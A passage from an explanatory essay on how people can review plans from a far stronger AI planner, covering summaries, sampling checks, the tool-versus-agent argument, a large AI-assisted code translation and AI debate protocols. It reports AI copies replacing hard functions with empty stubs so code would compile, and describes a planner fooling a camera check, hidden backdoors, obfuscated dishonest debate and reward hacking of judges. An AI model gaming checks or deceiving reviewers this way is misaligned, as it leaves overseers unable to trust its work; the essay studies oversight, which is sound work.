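A crowded frontier weakens the same-choice claim more than the small-loss claim. With three options, a slightly wrong weight usually leads to the same choice as the right one. With 84, it often leads to a different choice, but that option is likely to be nearby on the frontier and almost as good, as the flat maximum predicts. A reviewer who gives the planner rough weights and asks for the best option will probably lose little on the attributes the weights cover.

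Attributes missing from the list are a bigger problem. Suppose each option has a listed value and an unlisted remainder, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.5, because cutting corners on something unlisted tends to improve what the list covers. The planner picks the option with the highest listed value.

| Options searched | Listed value of the chosen option | Its remainder |
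|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 300 | 2.9 | −1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | −1.9 |

The harder the planner searches, the worse the chosen option does on everything the list leaves out. The total still improves, because the listed gains are twice the unlisted losses. But if the remainder varies three times as much as the listed value, the total falls from −0.4 with three options to −1.9 with 10,000, and the reviewer would have done better with a weaker planner. The planner in this example does exactly what the reviewer asked, without deceiving anyone. The harm comes from the gap between the list and what the reviewer cares about. If the listed value and the remainder were uncorrelated, the remainder would average zero however many options the planner searched.

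### Complicated means and simple ends

A plan can be hard to understand because it works in a complicated way or because its results are complicated, but a reviewer only has to understand the results. For example, a chess program may examine millions of positions before choosing a move, but a game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. Someone choosing between two moves needs to know the chances of each result and how much a draw is worth on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1.

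| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth 0.5 | Value if a draw is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 55% | 10% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Most players should choose A, but a player who needs a win to take the match should choose B. They can make this choice without knowing anything about the search, even if both moves depend on lines that no human would find.

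They do have to trust the percentages. If ten of the 50 draws predicted for A in every 100 games turned out to be losses, A would be worth 0.60 and would have no advantage. Players trust strong chess programs because the programs have won so many games, but a town that builds one sewage works has no such record for judging its planner's estimates.

Chess is also unusually simple because only the result counts. Losing a knight doesn't matter if the player goes on to win. In construction, the methods affect people directly through road closures and noise, and in war they include casualties. A reviewer can ignore a plan's methods only after listing which of their effects matter in themselves. This is the same task as listing objectives, which the business students did badly, and it gets harder when the methods are unfamiliar.

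Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, described a related problem in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner only wants the diamond to stay there, and approves a plan if the system's predicted camera footage shows the diamond in place. A plan that protects the diamond passes this test, but so does one that lets a thief take it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Although the owner's goal is simple, the owner can't tell the two plans apart from the predicted footage alone.

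### The argument over AI that only advises

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2012. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, wanted to make sure that any AI much smarter than people had goals that were good for them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that simply switching on such an AI would be more than 90 percent likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the theory behind it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

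Karnofsky proposed building a "tool" instead of an "agent". Both would calculate which action does best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would summarise the calculation for a user, including the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, and lets a driver who dislikes it change the settings to get another. He argued that almost all software could work this way, and that a tool with no goal of its own would have no reason to trick its user.

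Yudkowsky replied that the summary was the hard part. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn, the full explanation is a search tree of billions of sequences of moves. If an advanced planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. He added that requiring plans to be understandable creates new problems. A program that chooses its explanations for their effect on the user has to model the user, and the explanation with the best effect may be false. A program that aims only for accurate predictions may choose a gloomy prognosis that comes true because the patient believes it and gives up.

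The Deep Blue example is weaker than it looks, because a player doesn't need the search tree, only good reason to think the move will work, and the program's record provides that. The Rubik's cube, which Yudkowsky's reply also mentions, illustrates this point better. Mathematicians and programmers took decades to find a method that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer, but anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. The protein is an intermediate case, because nobody can check how it folds by reading the sequence, but a laboratory can make it and test it before any patient takes it. So his examples differ in whether people can see the result before committing. The hardest plans to review are those whose results appear only after people can no longer stop them, and these plans also have no track record.

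Karnofsky's argument has the same weakness. Google Maps is safe to follow partly because a driver who ends up on the wrong street can turn round. Karnofsky was right that feedback matters, but showing a plan before carrying it out provides feedback only if the viewer can recognise a bad plan.

Yudkowsky granted that an advising AI might turn out to be the best design, but wrote that he had made little progress in describing precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The question still matters, because requiring human approval adds safety only in cases where the human would refuse.

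Stuart Armstrong examined the same proposal in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He expected the most effective plan to be a list of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email, whose purpose no reader could see. People would then depend entirely on the summary, and he concluded that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem". If the planner's designers left something out of their definition of a good summary, such as human autonomy, the planner would sacrifice it. The same pattern appears in the table of searched options, where the remainder got worse as the search widened.

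Armstrong did find one advantage in advice. If a plan did obvious harm in its first steps, the people carrying it out would notice and stop. But a planner that ranks plans by whether they will succeed will tend to favour plans that people can't stop once they start, or won't want to stop until it is too late. A reviewer who relies on stopping halfway therefore needs to ask specifically whether people could and would stop the plan in time.

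### A few questions about the results

Later writers have tried to list the few things a reviewer must know about a plan even when the rest is too hard to understand. Their lists roughly amount to whether people will be safe, whether they will stay in control, and whether they can undo the plan.

The basic idea comes from the Substack essay *What Success Might Look Like*, which imagines the head of an AI company directing research he can't understand. The essay argues that people don't need to know how a superintelligent system achieves something, only what it does to the variables they already recognise, much as consumers can tell when a product is broken without knowing how to make one. If they can't judge a result, they should get the AI's help in reshaping the problem until they can. The essay assumes that earlier work has solved the technical problem of making AI systems follow instructions.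 It concedes that the human supervisor would not catch a system that meant to deceive him, and relies on other AI systems to catch it.

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a reason why the questions might be easy to answer. The typical ways for people to lose control of AI would involve violence, coercion, blatant lawbreaking or obvious manipulation, so anyone watching would know that something had gone badly wrong. He suggests that borderline cases of manipulation usually matter less, because whatever makes them borderline also makes them less bad. But he also expects that people may soon find it hard to understand the choices AI systems make on their behalf. And a reviewer has to answer the questions before the plan starts, when there is nothing to watch yet.

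Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group writes scenarios of AI development, puts more weight on the third question. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, describes his proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. One of its four principles is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it, so that neither could race ahead with the extra computing power. So a planner sometimes has to give something up to keep a plan reversible. Kokotajlo also warns that AI systems may have hidden faults that appear only when it is too late to fix them, and he expects their work to become too complex for humans to understand.

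The most direct case against relying on human judgement is in *Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compares people supervising much smarter systems to first graders supervising people with several doctorates. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, he says, a human rater wouldn't know whether the code contained a security backdoor. He accepts that judging work is easier than producing it, since a reader can assess in a couple of hours a paper that took him months to write. But he argues that this helps only up to a point, because the language model GPT-3 couldn't reliably detect bad behaviour by its successor GPT-4.

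His backdoor example is also a problem for the three questions, because "will people be safe?" is short but as hard to answer as the backdoor question when the danger lies in the details. The questions still help the reviewer decide where to spend effort. "Can they undo it?" is probably the most useful, because a good answer makes the other two less important. If the town can close the new sewage works and reopen the old one, the harm from a wrong forecast is limited to lost money and a bad year.

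They also work better for ruling plans out than for choosing among them. All four of the town's sewage plans would pass, so the council would still have to weigh cost against swimming days. Plans can pass individually but still fail together. If each of 200 approved plans removed half a percent of the decisions that people could still reverse, only 37 percent of those decisions would remain reversible, although no single approval would have looked important.

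### What a simpler copy loses

DeepMind's 2017 results for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, show how much strength can be lost when a simpler method replaces a strong one. The full program, which combined a neural network with a search of possible continuations, had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it rated highest, reached 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The search added 2,130 points, and the network alone was still far too complicated for anyone to read.

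Simpler tasks give the opposite result. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama (2018) developed VIPER, a method that copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The tree first learns from examples of what the network does. It then plays the game itself and learns from what the network would have done in the situations it reached. VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would make the result much worse, so the tree keeps the distinctions that matter most. On a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart, the trees did as well as the networks. The researchers could also prove things about the trees, for example that one of them never lost a toy version of Pong.

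But their Pong program received a handful of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the picture on the screen. This made the problem easier, because someone had already chosen the right cues and the tree only had to combine them. The tree also had hundreds of branches. A computer could check it, but few people would call it a short explanation.

In a broader comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Hector Kohler and colleagues (2025) copied expert networks into several kinds of small program. They found that making a policy easier to follow doesn't necessarily hurt its performance and sometimes improves it. No kind of program gave the best balance of clarity and performance on every task. This supports the small-loss claim for some problems, but a reviewer couldn't use it to tell in advance whether a new problem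 is one of them. The benchmark tasks are also much easier than the problems people would want a superhuman planner to solve.

In poker, how much a player loses by simplifying a strategy can depend on the opponent. No-limit Texas hold'em has far too many situations for a computer to work out a strategy for each, so programmers group similar hands and bet sizes and solve the smaller game. Simplifying further can even help. Sam Ganzfried, Tuomas Sandholm and Kevin Waugh (2012) shifted strategies that mix several actions at random towards the most likely action. A program that used this idea won a division of the 2010 computer poker competition.

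Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling (2017) built an opponent solely to find the gaps left by the grouping. Leading programs that relied on grouping lost more than 3 big blinds a hand to it, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand, the average of the two forced bets. The same simplified strategies had been competitive against ordinary rivals, which weren't looking for their weak points.

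A reviewer who approves plans by a short rule is in a similar position. The rule may work well on the plans that human staff propose. But a planner that searches for whatever the rule approves will find the cases where the rule is wrong, if there are any, even though it isn't an opponent. So evidence that a simple rule lost little in the past does not carry over once somebody starts searching for plans that satisfy it.

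### Half a million lines of code

In 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner had to approve work by AI that he could not read in full. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which it was easy to make mistakes with memory. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

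About 64 copies of the model worked at once for most of 11 days and produced a change of just over a million lines. If Sumner had read 500 lines an hour, reading it would have taken him 2,000 hours, about a working year. He read a lot of it beside the original, but his approval rested mainly on a few other things:

- all of Bun's tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, and he had checked that the tests really ran
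- separate copies of the model, told to look for faults, had reviewed every change, and he had checked that they were catching real ones
- some commands that he ran himself worked

On one Linux system, the first of these condensed 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million checks into one line. The summary is legitimate because every check had to pass, so nobody had to weigh one against another. It works like dominance, since the new program matches the old one on every tested behaviour and is safer with memory.

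Bun was a good case for this. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and its tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. The translation kept the old structure, which made side-by-side comparison possible. Sumner also kept the decision reversible. He first tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, and when he accepted the whole translation, he did not yet release it as a finished version.

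Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke) that got past the approval, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, which is hard to catch by reading the two side by side. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a kind of safety check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the step was missing from the release even though test builds worked. Another mistake cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that the old one still had.

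The most telling failure happened earlier, after Sumner asked the model to get all the parts of the program to compile, meaning that the computer can build the code. Some copies of the model did this by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones, which would have compiled but done nothing. He noticed because he was reading the output as it appeared, and he changed the instructions. The full test suite would presumably have exposed the empty functions later, but a reviewer who had accepted "it compiles" as the summary would have approved them.

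The new version has since gone into wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to it in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, found some independent evidence of the switch in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a version number that Bun had not yet officially released and the names of 563 Rust files.

If Sumner had asked for a new program instead of a translation, there would have been no old version to compare it with. Someone would first have had to decide what the program should do and write tests for it, and a report that every test passed would have been only as good as those tests.

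## Checking a short summary before approving a plan

Jarred Sumner could approve a million lines of code he had not read in full because he had the old program and its tests to check them against. A town that builds one sewage works has neither, and its council may see only a page or two about the plan. The council can still catch many errors by taking six steps in order:

1. Write down what the plan should be judged on before reading the summary.
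2. Ask how many attributes account for 90 percent of the plan's lead over the next best option.
3. Change the weights within a plausible range and see whether the choice flips.
4. Ask for the remainder as a figure with an error range, and check it.
5. Ask which options the planner rejected, and on what grounds.
6. Approve the plan in stages if the town can undo the early ones.

### The reviewer's own list

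Reviewers have to list their own objectives before reading the summary, because people forget about half of their objectives and seeing someone else's list doesn't help them remember. They then compare the two lists and ask about anything that appears only on their own. An objective may be missing from the summary for a good reason, for example because all the options close roads for six months. In that case the planner should be able to say immediately what the shared level is.

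This step can reveal an attribute that the reviewer cares about and the planner dropped, but not one that neither of them thought of. In October 1962, for example, Kennedy's advisers could have listed every consideration they had thought of and still left out the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba.

### How much of the lead the summary explains

The second step shows whether a short summary of the plan is possible. The planner sorts the differences between the plan and its closest alternative from largest to smallest and adds them up. In the Department of Energy's comparison of waste sites, Yucca Mountain led Richton Dome by $1,119 million, and two attributes accounted for most of that lead.

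| Difference, largest first | Yucca Mountain's advantage ($ million) | Running total as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Repository cost | 1,500 | 134% |
| Transport cost | −430 | 96% |
| Environment and communities | 68 | 102% |
| Deaths | −19 | 100% |

Some differences favour the rival, so the running total can overshoot the lead. It is therefore useful to count how many differences it takes to bring the total within 10 percent of the lead and keep it there, which here is two. A memo that listed only repository cost would have overstated the lead by a third.

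For the pipeline design whose advantage came from 400 small details, the answer would be about 180. A reviewer given that answer knows that no list of main reasons can explain the choice, and that the fourth step will matter most.

The answer covers only the attributes and figures that the planner used, and it depends on which option the plan is compared with. If the next best option is nearly identical to the plan, the plan's lead is close to zero and a share of that lead means little, so the reviewer should ask for a comparison with the best option of a different kind.

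### Changing the weights

In the house example, the charming house beat the cheap one by 28 points with all four attributes included. To reverse that, the weight on closeness to the centre would have to fall from 0.85 to 0.45, or the weight on price would have to rise from 1 to 1.62. Both are large changes, so the choice looks safe.

It is less safe if several weights are wrong at once. Suppose every weight is off by the same percentage, each in the direction that hurts the charming house. The largest error that leaves it ahead is

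largest safe error = lead / sum over attributes of |weight × difference in scores|

Price contributes 45, closeness 59.5, character 30 and size 16.5, for a sum of 151. The largest safe error is therefore 28/151, or about 19 percent. Shubatt and Yang use the same ratio to measure how easy two options are to compare, so the choices that people find hardest are also the ones that small errors in the weights can reverse.

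The formula assumes the worst case, and errors in different directions would partly cancel. The bigger risk is testing too narrow a range of weights. Yucca Mountain stays ahead of Richton Dome if the errors in the weights are no larger than about half. But students who redid the analysis with their own values put Richton Dome first, using weights that differed from the managers' by far more than that. A reviewer should therefore test the weights of people who oppose the plan as well as small changes to the planner's. Changing the weights will not reveal a wrong fact or a missing attribute.

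### Checking the remainder

The planner should be able to estimate the total effect of everything the summary leaves out, for example "the other details favour Plan A by €3.6 million, give or take €1.8 million". The reviewer then has to decide whether to believe the estimate.

Take the two pipeline designs again, with differences measured in units of €100,000. Plan A leads by 40, and a summary that names the five largest differences accounts for about 4, which leaves a remainder of 36 spread over 395 details. Suppose the reviewer's staff pick some of the 395 at random, work out each difference for themselves, and multiply the average by 395. If the differences have a standard deviation s, and the staff check n out of N, the standard error of their estimate is

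standard error = N × s × √(1/n − 1/N)

| Details checked | Standard error of the estimated remainder | Chance that the estimate favours Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | 39% |
| 40 | 59 | 27% |
| 100 | 34 | 15% |
| 217 | 18 | 2% |
| 300 | 11 | under 0.1% |

Checking 40 details, a tenth of the list, gives an estimate of 36 for the remainder with a standard error of 59, which is nearly useless. The staff would have to check 217 details, more than half the list, to reduce the standard error to 18 and put the remainder two standard errors above zero.

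Spot checks work much better when a few items dominate. In the other version of the example, the five largest differences added up to 36, and the remaining 395 had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Checking ten of those 395 gives an estimate of their total with a standard error of 12. That total would have to be below −36 to reverse the choice, and its true value is about 4, so ten checks would nearly always be enough.

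Checking a summary with a random sample works only if the summary names the largest items. If the planner left a large drawback out of the five in the summary, a random sample of 40 items would have about a 10 percent chance of including it. The reviewer should ask for the whole list sorted by size, check every item at the top, and sample the rest.

The staff can also get a much more precise estimate from 40 checks by using the planner's own figures. Suppose the planner gives its estimate for every detail, and the staff choose 40 details at random and measure how far each estimate is from their own. This lets them estimate the planner's average error, and errors usually vary less than the differences themselves. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the corrected remainder is 18, as good as 217 checks made without the planner's figures. The planner must commit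 to its figures before anyone draws the sample.

The method is good at detecting an average bias, which is the error to worry about because overstating each detail by only €10,000 would eliminate Plan A's lead. But it misses any mistake the staff share with the planner. For example, if both rely on the same faulty soil survey, their figures will agree.

### Rejected options

Describing all 297 designs that a planner rejected out of 300 wouldn't be useful, so the planner can group them by reason and describe the best design in each group, as in this invented example.

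| Reason for rejection | Designs | Best design in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Another design was at least as good on every attribute | 221 | – |
| Roads closed for more than six months | 54 | Seven months of closures, €5 million cheaper than the plan |
| Regional government unlikely to give permission | 22 | €9 million cheaper than the plan |

The first group needs little attention if the list of attributes is complete. The second shows what the six-month limit costs, and the council may decide that one more month is worth €5 million. The third rests on a political forecast, like the one that kept the $1.2 trillion stimulus out of Obama's memo. The council may know the regional government better than the planner does.

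The table can't show designs that the planner never considered. To test for this, the council could ask an outside engineer to sketch one design, then check whether the list includes anything similar. If it doesn't, the planner probably searched more narrowly than a list of 300 designs suggests.

### Approving in stages

Building the first part of a plan tests the planner's forecasts, but it also makes stopping more expensive. On the council's values, the pipeline costs the equivalent of €48 million and the new site €52 million, and the main uncertainty is the price of pipe for the 20-kilometre route. Laying the pipe first and paying for everything else later would test the forecast of that price, but it would also make the pipeline more expensive to abandon.

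| Pipe already laid | Price per km above which the town should switch to the new site |
|---|---|
| None | €1.70 million |
| 2 km | €1.89 million |
| 5 km | €2.27 million |
| 10 km | €3.40 million |

The threshold rises because the town can't recover money already spent on pipe, whichever plan it finishes. After ten kilometres, finishing would still be the cheaper choice even if pipe cost twice the price that would have ruled the plan out at the start. The council should therefore start with a small step that tests the most doubtful forecast, and write down in advance what result would make it stop. Building one trial kilometre would be enough to test pipe prices. Working in stages helps much less with harms that appear only at the end, such as a works that runs but leaves the river dirtier than promised.

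### When nobody can find the mistake

All these checks assume that somebody can judge a single detail. With a much stronger planner, even one detail may be too complicated for the reviewer's staff. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to help. The two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

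Later versions break the question into smaller ones. If one system has written a large change to a program, its opponent might claim that one function returns the wrong value. They argue about that function, then about one step in it, and finally about which version of a library the program uses. A human can settle that last point without understanding the rest.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this idea. They had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, often on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

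Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. Standard tests quickly show that such a number has factors, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking some value X and making two claims, that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the same thing happens at each level, and almost every small claim the judge looks at will be true.

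The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument, claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a mistake but can't show where. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could avoid being fooled in the factoring case by learning that testing whether a number has factors is easier than finding them. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

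This is a harder version of the sampling problem. The town learned little about Plan A from random checks because its small differences varied so much. In an obfuscated argument, each check gives a clear answer but almost always misses the flaw. If one step in 400 is wrong and the whole argument depends on it, 40 random checks will find it 10 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

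### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. The prover's reward increases with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

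Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimator is off by about 1 percentage point.

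The price is that an honest prover can lose too. An estimator that wants to defeat a true claim can be slightly too doubtful about every part, and these small doubts may add up to a large doubt about the whole. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. Start from the correct answers to the smaller claims, and replace them with uncertain ones, so that each answer taken separately has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The errors may be connected in any way. The way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such set of uncertain answers,

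probability that the overall conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold at every point the honest prover's debate might reach. If ρ is small, small doubts about the parts can cause only a small doubt about the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being wrong and the majority is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all of its 400 steps, one wrong step chosen at random always ruins the conclusion, but each step has only a 1/400 probability of being wrong, so ρ is 400.

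The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because the definition of stability used the probability of each answer given the others. The definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026, which considers each answer separately.

The protocol needs stability to let an honest prover win with a true claim, but not to stop a dishonest one. It rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is unstable, so a reviewer who used it would turn down some good plans, especially those in which every step has to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for such claims and use debate for those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's work may grow about eightfold with every extra part in a split.

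A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these limits but keeps the stability condition. The opponent can either show that the prover's argument is too unstable, in which case the prover loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue. If the prover says that two thirds of the studies support a claim and the majority does not, at least a quarter of the studies it cites must be wrong. Each random check then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error, and ten checks have about a 94 percent chance. If the prover cites 50 studies out of 99, one error could overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

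This guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't look at how people reach them. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, it takes on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, judgments to find a flaw. So stability appears to be a real limit on this kind of checking.

The town could apply the same reasoning to Plan A's claim to be better on most of the 400 details. The planner lists 216 details on which it says Plan A is better. If the claim is false, at least 16 of those are wrong, and 40 random checks would find at least one error about 97 percent of the time. But if the planner was right about 95 percent of the listed details, about 11 would be wrong and 205 right, so the claim would still be true, yet 40 checks would find an error about 90 percent of the time. Treating any error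 as proof of dishonesty makes sense only if an honest planner can get every detail right. Even if Plan A is better on most details, it may not be better overall, because that depends on the size of the differences.

### Tests of debate

The first attempt to train AI systems with prover-estimator debate did not work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models, with about one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and in a sample debate its probabilities were near 50 percent at every level. The prover often split claims into parts that had little to do with them, and its behaviour hardly changed during training.

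Guan and Hou say the failure doesn't refute the theory. They attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives and what the training method can learn, and say it is not only a matter of scale. Their experiments can't rule out scale as the only cause, because the models were too weak to take part in a proper debate. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, so whether the protocol handles them in practice is still unknown.

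Other experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were correct 41 percent of the time before a debate and 58 percent after it. That is a useful gain, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. The researchers also report a benefit on related topics, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, but chance could easily produce a difference that size.

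*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made AI systems less likely to exploit flaws in how a judge scores them. The researchers warn that results may differ for value judgments and ambiguous questions, where a judge has no objective answer to check against and may struggle to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Their judge was also built much like the system it supervised, unlike a human reviewing a far stronger planner. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight found that debate worked best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the supervised system, but that all four worked less well as the supervised system got stronger.

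A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that rules that keep each statement accurate don't control what else the debate conveys, and that the choice and framing of true evidence can influence later judgments. The daily video of successful strikes on Iran could mislead in the same way, even if every clip was genuine.
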